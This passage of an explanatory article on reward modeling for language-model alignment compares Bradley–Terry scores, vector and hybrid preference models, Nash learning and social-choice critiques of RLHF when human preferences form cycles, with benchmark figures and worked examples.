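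The results of training language models were mixed. Zhang and colleagues used each preference model to train Llama 3 8B for three rounds, then measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. With the smaller preference models and one training method, the win rate was 45.6% with vectors and 42.1% with scores. But the model trained with vectors wrote longer answers. After a correction for length, the win rates were 36.1% with vectors and 40.0% with scores. In all four settings, vectors had a lower corrected win rate than scores after the last round.

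### Separating quality from cycles

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* combines the two approaches. Its hybrid model gives each response a score and a vector, and adds the difference in scores to the result of the vector formula. A response that beats everything else can get a high score, so the vectors can represent cycles among the rest.

The paper tests this with artificial data in which one response beats three others that form a cycle. Both the hybrid and the four-dimensional vector model first learned to recognize the best response, which raised their accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid completed the first stage sooner and ended with higher accuracy. The two-dimensional vector model failed to learn the cycle.

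The gains on ordinary data are much smaller. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark whose tasks mostly involve picking the one good response out of four. For the models with vectors, it shows the better of the two sizes tested.

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Vectors | Score and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

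A model can pick one correct response without representing a cycle, so any benefit here must come from something else, such as a more flexible way of fitting the data. Some of the differences are also no larger than those that small design changes produce. For example, removing the rule that vectors have length 1 raised the larger hybrid's average on Llama from 70.67% to 71.25%. The paper highlights the hybrid's results on questions with several equally good answers, where its score on Llama rose from 73.53% to 74.51%, or from 75 to 76 correct answers out of 102.

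The hybrid did better when the researchers used it to train a language model. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the trained model scored 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for training with a Bradley–Terry model and 42.1% with vectors alone. With a stronger model, Gemma 2 9B, the hybrid reached a length-corrected win rate of 52.2% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with 48.8% for Bradley–Terry. GPT models judged the responses in these tests.

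The training schedule makes it hard to credit the cycles for this improvement. In round t, the method multiplies the difference in scores by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part therefore has no weight in the first round, 29% of its normal weight in the second and 42% in the third. Keeping it at full weight throughout lowered the AlpacaEval 2.0 result from 44.75% to 43.0%. The theory also requires the vectors to average to zero, but in one trained model they did not, so they probably captured some overall quality as well as cycles.

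### When the choice of method matters little

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) shows that the choice between a score and a game matters little when the cyclic part of the preferences is small. Bradley–Terry scores require the strengths of preference around any three responses to add up to zero, and the paper measures the cyclic part by how far they are from doing so.

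A third method, which has been compared with RLHF and Nash learning, starts from one response and repeatedly replaces it. The chance of moving to a given response depends on how strongly people prefer it to the current one and how often the original model writes it. After many steps, the method produces each response with a stable frequency, whatever the starting response.

When the cyclic part is small, Nash learning and the replacement method differ from RLHF by the same small correction, and from each other by even less. The first round of either method gives nearly the same policy as RLHF with each response's average strength as its score. The second round adds the correction for cycles, and later rounds change little, so a developer who runs only two rounds would get most of the benefit. A simulation with 20 items matched this prediction, but Koriyama and Liang did not test it on a language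 model.

Even a strong cycle may have no effect on the final policy. If the original model writes A, B and C equally often and the cycle on the mole question is perfectly balanced, all three methods leave the model unchanged. RLHF does so because the scores are equal, and the other two do so because each response wins as often as it loses. The methods give different results when the original model favours one response or when the majorities differ in size.

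### Whether a single score is good enough

Critics of reward models argue that a single score can misrepresent people even when their preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses ABC and 40% rank them BCA. A majority prefers A to each of the other responses. But if every pair is judged equally often, B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these judgments puts B first.

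The Borda count would give the same ranking. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with proving that unrestricted Bradley–Terry scores always produce the Borda ranking. Whether that is a fault depends on the aim. B may be the better compromise, because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40% of people rank A last.

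Ge and colleagues found a more serious problem with reward models that describe each response by a fixed list of features and score it with a weighted sum of them. They prove that fitting the weights with the Bradley–Terry penalty, or a wide range of similar ones, can produce a model that ranks a response below another that everyone considers worse. The fitted model can also fail to return the ranking that agrees with all the majority preferences, even when some weights would produce it.

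Their proof uses three responses and a near copy of each. Everyone prefers the copy of one response, C, to C itself, but the two are so similar that this preference has almost no effect on the fit. The larger differences between the other responses determine the weights, and with those weights C scores higher than its copy. Fitting the weights to majority preferences instead of individual ones solves the problem with majorities but not the one with unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues therefore design a different rule that avoids both problems. Their results apply less directly to real reward models, which usually learn their features as well as the weights.

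Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF works well in practice, despite failing such tests, because developers usually collect only one judgment per pair. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 100%, and Bradley–Terry training ranks the responses by their number of wins, which is known as the Copeland rule. A response that beats all the others comes first, even if some of the responses below it form a cycle. If several people judge each pair, the developer can get the same guarantee by replacing their judgments with the majority verdict before training.

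The guarantee covers the recorded judgments, which may differ from what most people prefer. Suppose a different person, chosen at random from the population above, judges each pair. Then A comes first only 36% of the time, B comes first 40% of the time, and the judgments form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. If the majority of five people decides each pair instead, A comes first 47% of the time. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts may also average the judgments across them, which would again give the Borda count.

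Xiao and colleagues also test whether RLHF produces a suitable distribution of responses, not only the right winner. They find that RLHF preserves the ratios between preferences when scores can represent those preferences, but is not fair to subgroups when preferences form cycles. Their defence of reward models is therefore compatible with arguments for using other methods when groups disagree.

Even a reward model that fits people's judgments perfectly can rank responses wrongly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who fall back on habits, such as favouring a familiar format, when they do not pay full attention. Bradley–Terry scores can represent a consistent habit exactly, but they then put the wrong response first whenever the habit outweighs the difference that people would see on reflection.

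### What to do with a cycle

A language model has to give the user an answer even when the preference model represents a cycle. Swamy and colleagues defend choosing that answer at random. If a reward model has to break a tie between responses that different groups prefer, noise in the data determines which group loses, and that group then loses every time. With a random choice, each group gets the response it prefers some of the time.

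This protection for minorities disappears when one response beats all the others. In the population where 60% rank the responses ABC and 40% rank them BCA, Nash learning always produces A, which the 40% like least. Koriyama and Liang also question whether preparing the model for the worst possible opponent suits the task, since users are not opponents.

Whether randomizing is reasonable depends on what caused the cycle. If the three responses to the mole question are all safe and differ only in style, giving each to a third of users is fair. But if the kindest response leaves out a warning sign of cancer, a third of users would get worse medical advice because other people value kindness. Ge and colleagues distinguish raters who are estimating a common truth, for whom fitting one set of scores makes sense, from raters with legitimately different values. The developer should try to find the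 true answer when there is one, rather than randomize.

According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, cycles can also come from raters who pay more attention to some pairs than to others. They can also come from someone like Ben, who misreports on purpose. Under Nash learning, his lie would cut A's share of the answers from 100% to a third. Asking people to judge the pairs again, more carefully or with reasons, is better than building such a cycle into the model.

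When the cycle reflects real differences between users, letting each user choose can serve them better than any fixed policy. In Koriyama and Liang's example, a user keeps asking for new responses until their favourite appears. If the model picks at random each time, this takes three attempts on average. If it instead offers the response that most people prefer to the one just rejected, a user who wants A gets it on the first, second or third attempt, depending on whether the model starts with A, B or C, so the average is two. This method always reaches the user's favourite because the majority preferences form a cycle. If the model first asked whether the user cares most about accuracy, brevity or kindness, it would need only one response.
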